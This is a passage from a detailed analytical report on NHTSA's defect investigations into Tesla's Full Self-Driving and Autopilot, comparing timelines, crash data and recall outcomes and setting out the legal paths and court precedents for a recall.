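| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 262 days by December 5, 2026 |

The engineering analysis should end by March 18, 2027, under ODI's standard. If it takes as long as the average in the audit, it will last until December 2028. The audit sampled only 27 investigations of five kinds. Eleven were still open when the auditors did their analysis, so the true averages must be higher. Investigations from 2021 had shorter averages, but half of those were also unfinished, so this isn't evidence that ODI had become faster.

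ODI took 106 days to send its letter, and Tesla then had up to 83 days to respond. That left less than six months of the target year for ODI to study the answers, run any tests and convene a panel.

ODI's staff gave the auditors reasons for delays that included limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. The divisions the auditors examined grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of new investigations barely changed. NHTSA sought funding for another 26 positions in its 2023 budget. It lost staff in the federal job cuts of 2025, so the 2021 figure is a poor guide to ODI's current capacity.

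The auditors also found documents missing from 22 of 24 investigation files and warned that ODI could lack a record of what was said in meetings with manufacturers. Tesla has met with ODI several times about the FSD case, so poor records could hurt the investigation if the company later disputes what it told the agency.

An earlier audit, reported by Automotive Fleet, found that ODI had no systematic process for completing investigations on time or for deciding when to use the test center. DOT OIG (2015) criticized the office's statistics because ODI had not worked out what its early-warning data would look like if there were no defects. Without that baseline, ODI could not distinguish a real trend from chance.

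A long investigation does not mean a recall is likely. On July 2, 2026, the date of the FSD letter, NHTSA closed a 2022 preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### The inquiry into traffic violations

ODI is also running a second investigation of FSD. It opened PE25012 on October 7, 2025, after reports that cars using FSD had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and reports 23 injuries and no deaths.

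Owners' complaints accounted for 44 of the 58 incidents, but for none of the nine crashes in the visibility case. Drivers are more likely to notice their car running a red light than a missing alert. Some failures appeared to be repeatable, because several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

The central question in both investigations is whether the driver had enough time to intervene. In PE25012, ODI is asking whether FSD sometimes makes a dangerous move so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver cannot stop it. In several incidents, cars stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection. Their cameras may have had a clear view, so a better fog detector would not necessarily have helped.

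By December 2025 the number of incidents had risen to 80, according to Electrek. ODI sent Tesla detailed questions that month in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The answers were due on January 19, 2026, but Tesla obtained four extensions.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated January 15, gives Tesla's reasons for requesting the first extension. A keyword search had returned thousands of irrelevant records, and staff still had 8,313 to review by hand at about 300 a day. Tesla also complained that it had to answer two other large requests at the same time, one about late crash reports and one about door handles. It called this "unduly burdensome" and said it affected the quality of its answers.

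Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions for only about ten incidents a week. At that pace, 80 incidents would take two months, but the nine known visibility crashes would take about a week. Finding visibility crashes that Tesla has not yet identified may be harder, because its data labels have gaps.

NHTSA granted the second extension on February 20 and a third on March 4. The last extension, approved on March 20, gave Tesla until April 17, 88 days after the original deadline, to finish one answer. By early December 2026, the case had been open for almost 14 months, with no public sign that ODI had closed or upgraded it.

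ODI's work on Tesla has continued to grow. On October 9, 2026, the office opened a file on a petition alleging that the company's robotaxis speed through active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, counted the petition as the third federal action on Tesla's driverless fleet in about five weeks. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

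## The earlier Autopilot investigation and how the two cases compare

The closest precedent for the FSD case is ODI's investigation of Autopilot. It began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes and led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023. ODI doubted that the recall had solved the problem and opened another investigation. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that this second investigation had finished.

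### From emergency scenes to driver attention

ODI opened the preliminary evaluation, PE21020, on August 13, 2021, covering an estimated 765,000 Teslas. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla hit one or more vehicles at an emergency scene. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. All the Teslas had been using either Autopilot or just its adaptive cruise control as they approached. Most of the crashes happened after dark, but crews had marked the scenes with measures such as flashing lights, flares and cones.

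By mid-September ODI had sent questions to Tesla and twelve other carmakers with Level 2 systems. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot NHTSA probe moves forward, will be compared with OEM systems* lists the twelve as BMW, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Stellantis, Subaru, Toyota and Volkswagen.

On June 8, 2022, after 299 days, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, covering an estimated 830,000 cars. ODI had added six crashes to the original list and dropped one, in which the Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with its lights off. That left 16 crashes at emergency or road maintenance scenes, which NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyzes.

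The drivers should have had time to react. Where ODI had video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Even the distracted driver in the earlier braking example needs 7.3 seconds to stop from 70 mph on a dry road. Yet in the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Most of the cars gave a forward-collision warning just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

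According to the cars' data, all 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, and only two had received an attention alert in the last five minutes. Most of the drivers therefore appeared to be doing what Autopilot required, yet they did not respond to a brightly lit scene ahead. This shifted the investigation from how well Autopilot detects fire trucks to how well it keeps drivers engaged.

ODI had also reviewed 191 crashes of many kinds. It removed 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or inconclusive evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was a driver who intervened ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, it was use of the system in places or conditions where Tesla's owner's manual warned of limitations. NHTSA's examples of such conditions include poor visibility, so the agency had noticed the problem more than two years before it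 opened the FSD case. It did not say how many of the crashes involved poor visibility.

### How ODI sorted 956 crashes

During the engineering analysis, ODI reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use at the time or shortly before. The counts in the table come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| ODI's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Kept? |
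|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 | Yes |
| Tesla lost traction, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 | Yes |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 | Yes |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 | No |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 | No |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 | No |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 | No |
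| Other | 37 | 0 | No |
| Total | 956 | 29 | 467 kept |

ODI had stronger evidence for some crashes than for others. It studied video, event recorders and data logs in depth for 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. The other 510 came from Standing General Order reports over the following year, and for these ODI relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some. It gave each assessment a confidence level and found that the second group supported similar conclusions.

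ODI set aside 489 crashes, about half. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024), the closing document, lists four reasons: insufficient data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or no connection to the investigation. It does not specifically explain why ODI excluded the 75 FSD Beta crashes. ODI most likely excluded them because it regarded FSD as a separate system. Its conclusions about Autopilot are therefore not based on crashes involving the software now under investigation. However, NHTSA also linked EA22002 to a February 2023 recall of FSD Beta over its behavior at intersections and its response to speed limits.

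The 211 frontal crashes did the most harm, killing 14 people and injuring at least 49. The true number of injuries is probably higher, because NHTSA's table gives no injury figures for the later group of crashes.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, ODI could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

- at least ten seconds in 19 crashes
- five to ten seconds in 40
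- two to five seconds in 42
- less than two seconds in eight

In 59 of the 109 crashes, a driver had at least five seconds to respond, enough for the slower driver in the earlier example to stop from 70 mph on a dry road. ODI argued that even with less than two seconds, an attentive driver could have made the crash less severe.

Few drivers used the time to brake or steer. In the 135 incidents where ODI could determine the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In one of ODI's examples, a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. ODI inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid the crash.

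The design could mislead drivers who switched off Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed but stopped steering to stay in its lane. A driver who had not noticed might expect the car to follow the next bend. ODI studied in detail 55 of the crashes that followed these accidental switch-offs, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

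In the low-traction crashes, drivers were using Autosteer on slippery roads, against Tesla's recommendations. When the tires lost grip, the car usually left its lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier. NHTSA treated these crashes as further evidence that Tesla's controls on the use of Autopilot were too weak, rather than blaming only the drivers for using it in those conditions.

As in the FSD case, ODI could not tell from the crashes how often drivers took over in time, and it could not calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an air bag deployment. A car may also fail to send data if it has no cellular signal. ODI found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about from its cars' data.

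NHTSA nevertheless concluded from how the crashes happened that there was a safety defect, even though owners had reported only 12 of the 467 crashes to the agency. The lack of complaints and the unknown crash rate in the FSD case are therefore gaps in the evidence, but neither has to prevent a recall.

### A comparison with twelve competitors

The letters to other carmakers helped ODI judge whether Tesla's design was unusual. ODI also drove competing cars and compared the systems' names, how much control each system took, where it could operate, how it responded to objects, how it kept drivers engaged, and how easily drivers could switch it on.

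NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" because Autopilot would do a lot of the driving in many places, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but did little to check that they were paying attention. NHTSA objected to the combination, so it might have accepted the same weak checks in a more limited system, or Autopilot with stricter ones.

For example, when a driver tried to adjust the car's path by steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Tesla drivers thus learned that taking part in the driving would end the assistance. Other systems that ODI tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed lane centering automatically. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors generally used words such as "assist" or "team".

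The agency's public summary gives no scores for individual systems, so it does not show how far Tesla was behind the next weakest. According to the summary, most of the competitors ODI questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so ODI did not simply compare crash counts.

### The July 2023 special order

Autopilot normally prompted drivers from time to time to apply a little force to the steering wheel. While ODI was examining whether these reminders were adequate, NHTSA learned of a setting that let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without them.

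On July 26, 2023, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, a set of questions that a company officer has to answer under oath. In the cover letter, Donaldson (2023), the agency's acting chief counsel, was concerned that Tesla had put the setting in customers' cars and that more drivers would try to activate it now that the public knew about it. Tesla had until August 25 to say how many cars had the setting, how drivers could turn it on, why customers had it, and whether it had been on in any crashes or near misses.

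Tesla faced a fine of up to $26,315 a day, and anyone who falsified or withheld information risked up to 15 years in prison. The answers are not public. NHTSA lists a memo about Tesla's request for confidentiality, dated the day of the deadline. The agency did not mention the setting in either of the two documents explaining its conclusions, so it is unclear whether the setting affected those conclusions.

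### A recall without agreement

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla on October 16, 2023. Over the next seven weeks, they discussed the voluntary recall the agency expected and the software changes Tesla was offering. Tesla decided on December 5 to recall the cars and filed its report on December 12, five working days later, which is the legal limit. The recall, 23V838, covered 2,031,220 vehicles from model years 2012 to 2023.

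In its recall report, Tesla wrote that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It said that in certain circumstances, Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with" Tesla's conclusion, which is true of the wording of the defect but leaves out Tesla's objection.

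Tesla's description of the risk is also relevant to the FSD case. It said a collision could become more likely if drivers failed to recognize that Autosteer was operating "in situations where its functionality may be limited". It also wrote that Autosteer may warn drivers, restrict their speed or tell them to take over when environmental conditions impair it. Tesla filed this report with NHTSA 15 days after the fatal crash near Rimrock. The report was about Autosteer and did not mention FSD.

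The remedy was an over-the-air update with five parts, which ODI described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realize that Autosteer had switched off | An optional setting in which one pull of the stalk starts Autopilot, and overriding the steering cancels the cruise control too |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
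| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car can use a cabin camera |
| Alerts were hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

These changes made drivers more likely to notice Autopilot's state and keep watching the road, but they did not make the system better at detecting fire trucks or limit it to the highways Tesla had designed it for.

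Tesla updated most of the recalled cars quickly, reaching about 90% by the first quarterly report, filed in May 2024. By January 2026, it had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures don't measure whether the software prevented crashes.

### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

ODI closed the engineering analysis on April 25, 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons for the query: crashes of cars that already had the update, the agency's own tests, and Tesla's choices about the remedy and other updates.

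ODI had found 20 such crashes. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of traction, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. According to NHTSA records, ODI listed no injuries or deaths, and none of the crashes was reported through an owner's complaint.

All three types of crash still happened after the recall, but the counts don't establish whether they had become less common. The 20 crashes therefore do not prove that the remedy failed. ODI had kept 216 crashes from roughly the last year of its earlier review, or about 18 a month, compared with about 4 a month in the four and a half months after the recall. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had already received the update, and crashes from the final weeks may not have reached ODI yet.

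NHTSA's test center in Ohio produced more direct evidence. Its staff tested cars before and after the update with a camera covered, presumably the one that watches the driver, and could not identify any difference in when the warnings to an inattentive driver began. The result was preliminary, and NHTSA did not report an equivalent one with the camera working. But it raised the possibility that the update had done little for cars without a usable cabin camera.

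ODI also questioned how much of the remedy would last. In cars already on the road, the one-pull setting was off by default and owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The drivers most confused about whether Autosteer was on may also be the least likely to look for the setting. Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the new checks that run after Autopilot starts.

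Tesla had also released two updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a film of water lifts the tires off the road. The other dealt with high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. It now asked why the company had left the updates out of the recall and whether it would file one for them.

Tesla's answers were due on July 1, 2024. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), dated August 21, gave the company another week to submit the last seven answers so that it could adapt its files to the agency's new upload system. The memo is the latest known filing in the case. By December 5, 2026, the query had apparently been open for more than 31 months, longer than ODI took to get from the first preliminary evaluation to the recall.

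### The two cases side by side

| | Autopilot | FSD in poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 11 crashes at emergency scenes | Four crashes in reduced visibility |
| Preliminary evaluation | 299 days | 517 days |
| Engineering analysis | 552 days to the recall, 687 to closure | 262 days by December 5, 2026, still open |
| Crashes at the upgrade | 16 at emergency or road maintenance scenes, 106 in a wider review | Nine |
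| Crashes at the end | 467, with 14 deaths | Not yet known; one death so far |
| Vehicles | 765,000, then 830,000, then 2,031,220 | 2,410,002, then 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | Controls too weak to keep drivers engaged | Software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately |
| NHTSA's tests | Evaluations of Teslas and competing cars, then a test of the remedy | None announced |
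| Remedy | Over-the-air update, adequacy still in question | None |

Both systems depend on an attentive driver to handle what the software misses. NHTSA applied its position on foreseeable misuse to Autopilot, and the same reasoning applies to a driver who relies on FSD in fog.

The low-traction crashes resemble the FSD case more closely than the emergency-scene crashes do. In both, drivers were able to use the system in conditions it could not handle. Tesla leaves drivers to judge whether a road is too wet for Autosteer, just as it leaves them to judge whether fog is too thick for FSD. The recall did not change that, and the one update known to address hydroplaning was separate from the recall.

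In both cases, Tesla also improved its software outside a recall, and NHTSA has asked why an update that may prevent crashes was not a safety recall. The Autopilot query has not yet produced a public answer, so it is little help in predicting how the agency will treat the updated fog and glare detector.

The two cases involve different faults. In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, but the driver was not ready to act. In the FSD case, the system may have lost visibility without warning the driver. Stricter attention checks, which made up most of the Autopilot remedy, would do little to help a driver who already passes them.

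The difference also affects how ODI can prove its case. ODI's measure of how long a hazard was visible to an attentive driver works well for a fire truck with flashing lights. In dense fog or low sun, the driver may not see the obstacle much sooner than the cameras do, and a crash may have been unavoidable at that speed whether the person or the system was driving. In those crashes, ODI would have to show that an earlier alert or a lower speed would have changed the outcome.

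On the other hand, a fault in the detector may be easier to reproduce, because engineers can test on a track whether FSD recognizes fog and issues an alert. Autopilot's success in keeping people engaged depends on how thousands of drivers behave over months, and ODI needed human-factors experts and comparisons with other cars to assess it.

Comparing nine FSD crashes with 467 Autopilot crashes exaggerates the difference between the cases, because the larger number comes from the end of an investigation. When ODI upgraded the Autopilot case, it had 16 crashes of the original type, along with a much larger collection of related crashes that has no counterpart in the FSD case. The 16 crashes alone injured 15 people and killed one, while the nine FSD crashes apparently injured one person and killed one.

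The Autopilot investigation began with crashes involving emergency vehicles and grew to cover almost any crash in which the driver was not engaged, which added hundreds more. ODI has instead narrowed the FSD investigation to the detection software, so the number of relevant crashes may stay small even if ODI finds a serious fault.

### When a recall might come

If the FSD engineering analysis took as long to produce a recall as the Autopilot one did, Tesla would file its recall report 552 days after March 18, 2026, on about September 21, 2027. ODI would close the case in early February 2028. Other ways of applying the precedent give quite different dates.

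| Interval taken from the Autopilot case | Length | Date of an FSD recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the preliminary evaluation to the recall | 851 days | February 15, 2027 |
| Opening of the engineering analysis to the recall | 552 days | September 21, 2027 |
| First information request of the engineering analysis to the recall | 481 days | October 26, 2027 |
| Engineering analysis, lengthened in proportion to the slower preliminary evaluation | 954 days | October 27, 2028 |

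The dates are 20 months apart, although they all come from the same precedent. They also all assume a recall, but the Autopilot case cannot show that there will be one.

Other Tesla cases have gone differently. ODI's evaluation of unexpected braking lasted more than four years and ended without a recall, although the closing file, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 reports. After a little over a year, the agency also closed an investigation of a feature for moving parked cars by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes but no injuries in that case. In a power steering case described by Quartz (2026), Tesla issued a recall about a year and a half after ODI began its preliminary evaluation, and ODI kept the engineering analysis open for more than a year after the recall.

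ODI has far fewer crashes to review in the FSD case than the 956 it had for Autopilot. That should save time, although any tests of old software in fog or low sun could offset the savings.

The last step in the Autopilot case was a negotiation. Fifty days after NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions, Tesla decided to recall the cars, even though it disagreed with the conclusions. If Tesla had refused, the agency would have had to request a recall and perhaps order one, which could have taken much longer. In 2021 Mark Fields, a former chief executive of Ford, said the investigation might take 18 months, according to Teslarati. It took almost 28 months to reach the recall.

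## How the investigation could end

The Autopilot investigation led to a recall that Tesla negotiated with NHTSA. The FSD case could end that way too, or ODI could close it without a recall. If Tesla refused to recall the vehicles, NHTSA could order a recall. The table cites sections of Title 49 of the U.S. Code.

| Ending | Who decides | Main document | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure without a recall | ODI | A closing summary | No duty for Tesla, though NHTSA can return to the subject |
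| Recall on Tesla's own decision | Tesla, under section 30118(c) | A defect report within five working days | Notice to owners (section 30119) and a free remedy (section 30120) |
| Recall after a request letter | Tesla, at ODI's request | ODI's letter, then Tesla's defect report | The same notice and remedy |
| Ordered recall | NHTSA, under section 30118(a) and (b) | An initial decision, then a final decision and order | A recall or a lawsuit |

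### Closure without a recall

ODI can close an engineering analysis on its own authority, with a summary that its director approves. This would not clear FSD, since when ODI closes a case, it normally states that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists and that NHTSA may act again if circumstances warrant it.

Anyone who disagreed could petition NHTSA under section 30162 to find a defect. The agency has 120 days to grant or deny a petition, and must publish its reasons for a denial within another 45 days. It often misses the 120-day deadline. DOT OIG found that ODI took 695 days to deny one petition.

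A petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas took far longer, about three and a half years. In June 2023, the petitioner asked NHTSA to recall about 2.2 million cars over an alleged electronic flaw. NHTSA found no basis for the theory, concluded that driver error had probably caused the incidents, and rejected the request, according to Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026). So NHTSA does accept driver error as an explanation when it finds no fault in the car. To blame driver error in the FSD case, Tesla would also have to explain why the drivers got late warnings or none.

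### Why NHTSA stopped investigating unexpected braking

NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas, PE22002, is the best recent guide to what persuades the agency to close a Tesla case. ODI approved the closure on June 29, 2026, and NHTSA announced it on July 2.

The case began in February 2022, after owners complained that their cars had slowed suddenly with nothing ahead while using FSD, Autopilot or adaptive cruise control. ODI initially estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars and later put the number at 695,000. After removing duplicates, it had about 25,900 incident reports from owners and Tesla, or roughly one for every 27 cars, although some owners may have reported more than once. None of the reports involved a crash or an injury.

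According to NHTSA's closing document, a typical car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. It stayed in its lane and did not stop, and the driver usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA concluded that following vehicles did not get close enough for this to lead to a collision.

If a car slows steadily by 15 mph over two seconds, a vehicle behind it at constant speed closes the gap by about 22 feet. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of about 205 feet, but a tailgater would have much less room. The gap keeps shrinking until the first car speeds up or the second slows down.

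Reports had also become rare. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two updates in early 2022 to address the braking, which may explain part of the decline. But NHTSA noticed that complaints had coincided with publicity, including news of the investigation, so some of the decline may be due to less publicity.

| | Unexpected braking | FSD in poor visibility |
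|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | About 25,900 reports | Nine crashes, with six more incidents under review |
| Deaths | None | One |
| Driver's chance to correct the fault | Usually good, because the driver could feel the braking and override it | Poor if the driver does not know the cameras have lost their view |
| Trend | Steep decline | Not public |
| Effect of Tesla's updates | Followed by fewer reports | By Tesla's analysis, one might have affected three of the nine crashes |
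| Latest stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |

NHTSA evidently gave more weight to the severity of the hazard than to the number of reports. It noted that some of the data fit the timing of Tesla's switch from radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, but it closed the case because of what it called "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

The braking case is a limited precedent because it ended at the preliminary stage, while ODI has already decided that the FSD case needs a deeper investigation. To get a similar closure, Tesla would probably have to show that its current detector alerts drivers early enough, that crashes of this kind have become rare, and that the cars people are driving have this software.

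### A recall that Tesla files itself

Tesla could end most of the uncertainty at any time by filing a defect report. Companies usually recall vehicles without pressure from NHTSA. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, the agency did not influence 88% of the 997 vehicle and equipment recalls that began in 2025. The other 12%, or about 120, followed an investigation.

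Filing early would let Tesla write the first public description of the defect and propose the remedy. Tesla could also limit the recall to cars without the newer detector, if it believed the version with that detector was safe. It could still dispute NHTSA's analysis while recalling the cars, as it did in the Autopilot recall.

If Tesla issued a narrow recall, ODI could keep the engineering analysis open for the remaining cars, or close it and open a recall query, as it did with Autopilot.

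If Tesla answered the July letter by telling NHTSA that it did not intend to file a recall, it could still file one later. If it later learned of a safety defect, perhaps while compiling the crash data, it would still have to report the defect.

### When ODI asks for a recall

If ODI concludes that the cars have a safety defect and Tesla does not act, ODI can send a recall request letter. In the letter, ODI states its tentative conclusion and asks Tesla to file a defect report. Tesla can refuse, because the letter is not an order.

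ARC Automotive, a maker of air bag inflators, did this. An inflator is the metal device that generates the gas to fill an air bag. If it ruptures, it can throw metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA had been investigating ARC's inflators since 2015. On April 27, 2023, ODI wrote that it had "tentatively concluded" that certain inflators were defective. ARC refused two weeks later (ARC Automotive, 2023).

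A request letter still puts pressure on a company by making the dispute public and showing that NHTSA is prepared to start the formal process. The company will also find it much harder to say later that it did not know of the hazard.

### Initial decision, final decision and court

If the manufacturer refuses to recall the vehicles, NHTSA can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, under section 30118(a) and 49 CFR 554.10. It publishes its reasons, and the manufacturer can dispute them. Other interested people can also comment, in writing or at a public meeting if NHTSA holds one. NHTSA can then make a final decision under section 30118(b) and 49 CFR 554.11. If it finds a safety defect, it must order a recall.

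The statute sets no deadline between the initial and final decisions. Two cases about air bag inflators show how much the time can vary. The other manufacturer in the table is DTN, a Chinese company whose name appears on replacement inflators that NHTSA believes importers brought in illegally.

| Step | ARC | DTN |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the investigation | 2015 | October 21, 2025 |
| Initial decision | September 2023 | April 2, 2026 |
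| Supplemental initial decision | August 2024 | None |
| Final decision and recall order | None as of May 2026 | April 29, 2026 |

In the ARC case, NHTSA scheduled a public meeting along with its *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver and Passenger Air Bag Inflators* (2023). Eleven months later it confirmed the decision in a supplement, which was meant to explain its reasoning in more detail and make sure the decision covered every vehicle and manufacturer a recall would affect.

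In December 2024, after reading the comments, NHTSA decided that the case needed more investigation, Fortune (2024) reported. The recall would have covered nearly 50 million inflators. NHTSA planned to send more questions to ARC, vehicle manufacturers and air bag module makers, and said it might invite further comments before considering a final decision. In May 2026, three years after ARC refused the recall, Sidley described the matter as still pending.

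NHTSA issued the DTN recall order 27 days after its initial decision. Sidley called it the agency's first recall order in decades. ODI had skipped the preliminary evaluation and gone straight to an engineering analysis, and NHTSA allowed comments on the initial decision only until April 17 (NHTSA, 2026). Sidley suggests that the agency moved so fast partly because the danger was urgent and partly because DTN was unlikely to mount a major legal fight in the United States.

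NHTSA's reasoning in its *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* is relevant to Tesla. The decision relied on 12 ruptures, which killed ten people and severely injured two. NHTSA had no overall failure rate because it could not estimate how many of the inflators were in the country. It rejected DTN's argument that faulty installation or another part might have caused the accidents, because it had police and autopsy reports and DTN offered no evidence for another cause.

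So NHTSA is willing to order a recall on a small number of incidents without knowing the rate. But every DTN inflator known to have been in a crash had ruptured and caused death or severe injury, a much stronger pattern than in the FSD crashes. Tesla can also offer video and logs, which DTN could not. These might show that the driver was inattentive, or that a person could not have seen the obstacle in time either.

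Tesla has the money to contest a recall and an American business to protect, so the ARC case is probably the better guide to how long a dispute could last. If ODI sent Tesla a letter requesting a recall in March 2027, when its one-year target for the engineering analysis expires, and the case moved at ARC's pace, NHTSA would still not have issued an order by March 2030.

If NHTSA ordered a recall, Tesla could carry it out or fight the order in federal court. The government can sue under section 30163 to enforce an order. The judge decides afresh whether there is a safety defect, and the government has to prove it. During the lawsuit, NHTSA can use section 30121 to make Tesla send owners a provisional notice of the alleged defect, which could reach them long before a remedy does.

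Financial penalties under section 30165 would be a limited threat because they are capped at about $139 million. Each car can count as a separate violation, so if Tesla refused to recall 3.2 million cars, the penalties could reach that cap after only 5,000 of them. A court order to carry out the recall would matter more.

Few disputes get that far. According to Sidley, even cases in which NHTSA made an initial decision have typically ended in a voluntary recall or another settlement. In practice, NHTSA's power to order a recall mainly gives companies a reason to negotiate.

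### How often engineering analyses lead to recalls

There appears to be no current published figure for the share of engineering analyses that end in a recall. In Sidley's analysis, 12% of recalls in 2025 followed an investigation, but this does not mean there is a 12% chance that Tesla will recall FSD.

Dividing those 120 or so recalls by the number of investigations would not give the rate either. ODI opened an average of 21 preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, far fewer than the number of influenced recalls in 2025. One investigation can lead several manufacturers to recall vehicles, and other kinds of inquiry can also produce recalls.

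Any rate would also be imprecise, because so few of those cases were engineering analyses. If, for example, 14 of 20 engineering analyses had ended in recalls, the observed rate would be 70%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88% (95% confidence interval).

A rate based only on closed cases would also leave out those that stay open for years, as the FSD case could. At the end of 2020, ODI had 18 open engineering analyses, according to the consulting firm Stout (2021). Fifteen had been open for more than a year, and the oldest for 14 years.

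Recalls are probably more common after an engineering analysis than after a preliminary evaluation, because ODI can close weaker cases before upgrading them. The engineering analyses of Autopilot and of Tesla's power steering both involved recalls. ODI has closed the steering case, which covered 376,241 cars, Reuters reported. Two cases are too few to predict the outcome of this one, which will depend on whether the evidence meets the legal test.

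### What makes a risk unreasonable

The courts developed that test largely in lawsuits between the government and General Motors. NHTSA explained in its 2016 bulletin that deciding whether a defect exists usually means examining past failures, while deciding whether it relates to safety means assessing future risk. In general, a risk is unreasonable if the defect will probably contribute to more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths.

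The 1975 case known as *Wheels* concerned pickup trucks whose wheels broke, often after owners had overloaded them. It established the rule that failures can count toward finding a defect even when they result from carelessness the manufacturer could foresee. The court said the Safety Act also protects drivers who are careless or don't follow the manufacturer's instructions.

Under the same ruling, whether a number of failures is "significant" depends on factors including the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, the part's importance to safe driving, and how much harm a failure causes. So ten failures of a steering part may be significant even if ten failures of a radio would not be.

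In *Pitman Arms* (1977), a steering part in Cadillacs could break and leave the driver unable to steer. GM produced a risk analysis predicting how many people the defect would injure or kill during the cars' remaining life, but the court still found the risk unreasonable. NHTSA relies on this case and others for the principle that some defects are safety-related in themselves, however few accidents they are likely to cause. Its examples include defects that cause a fire, a loss of control or the failure of a critical component.

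*Carburetors*, decided the same year, was about fuel leaks that could set an engine on fire. GM's cars were old and few future injuries were likely, but the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number was unreasonably large for such a dangerous fault. NHTSA reads the ruling to mean that a hazard like this is safety-related even if nobody has yet been hurt and the expected number of failures is falling. However, GM had not disputed that the carburetors were defective, so the ruling would help NHTSA prove that a defect in FSD's detector is dangerous, but not that the detector is defective.

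In 1988, the government lost the *X-Cars* case, in which it argued that the brakes on GM's 1980 compact cars could lock the rear wheels and cause skids. Other cars skid too, so it mattered whether the GM cars skidded more often. NHTSA cites the case for the principle that a defect finding may depend on how a vehicle's failure rate compares with that of similar vehicles.

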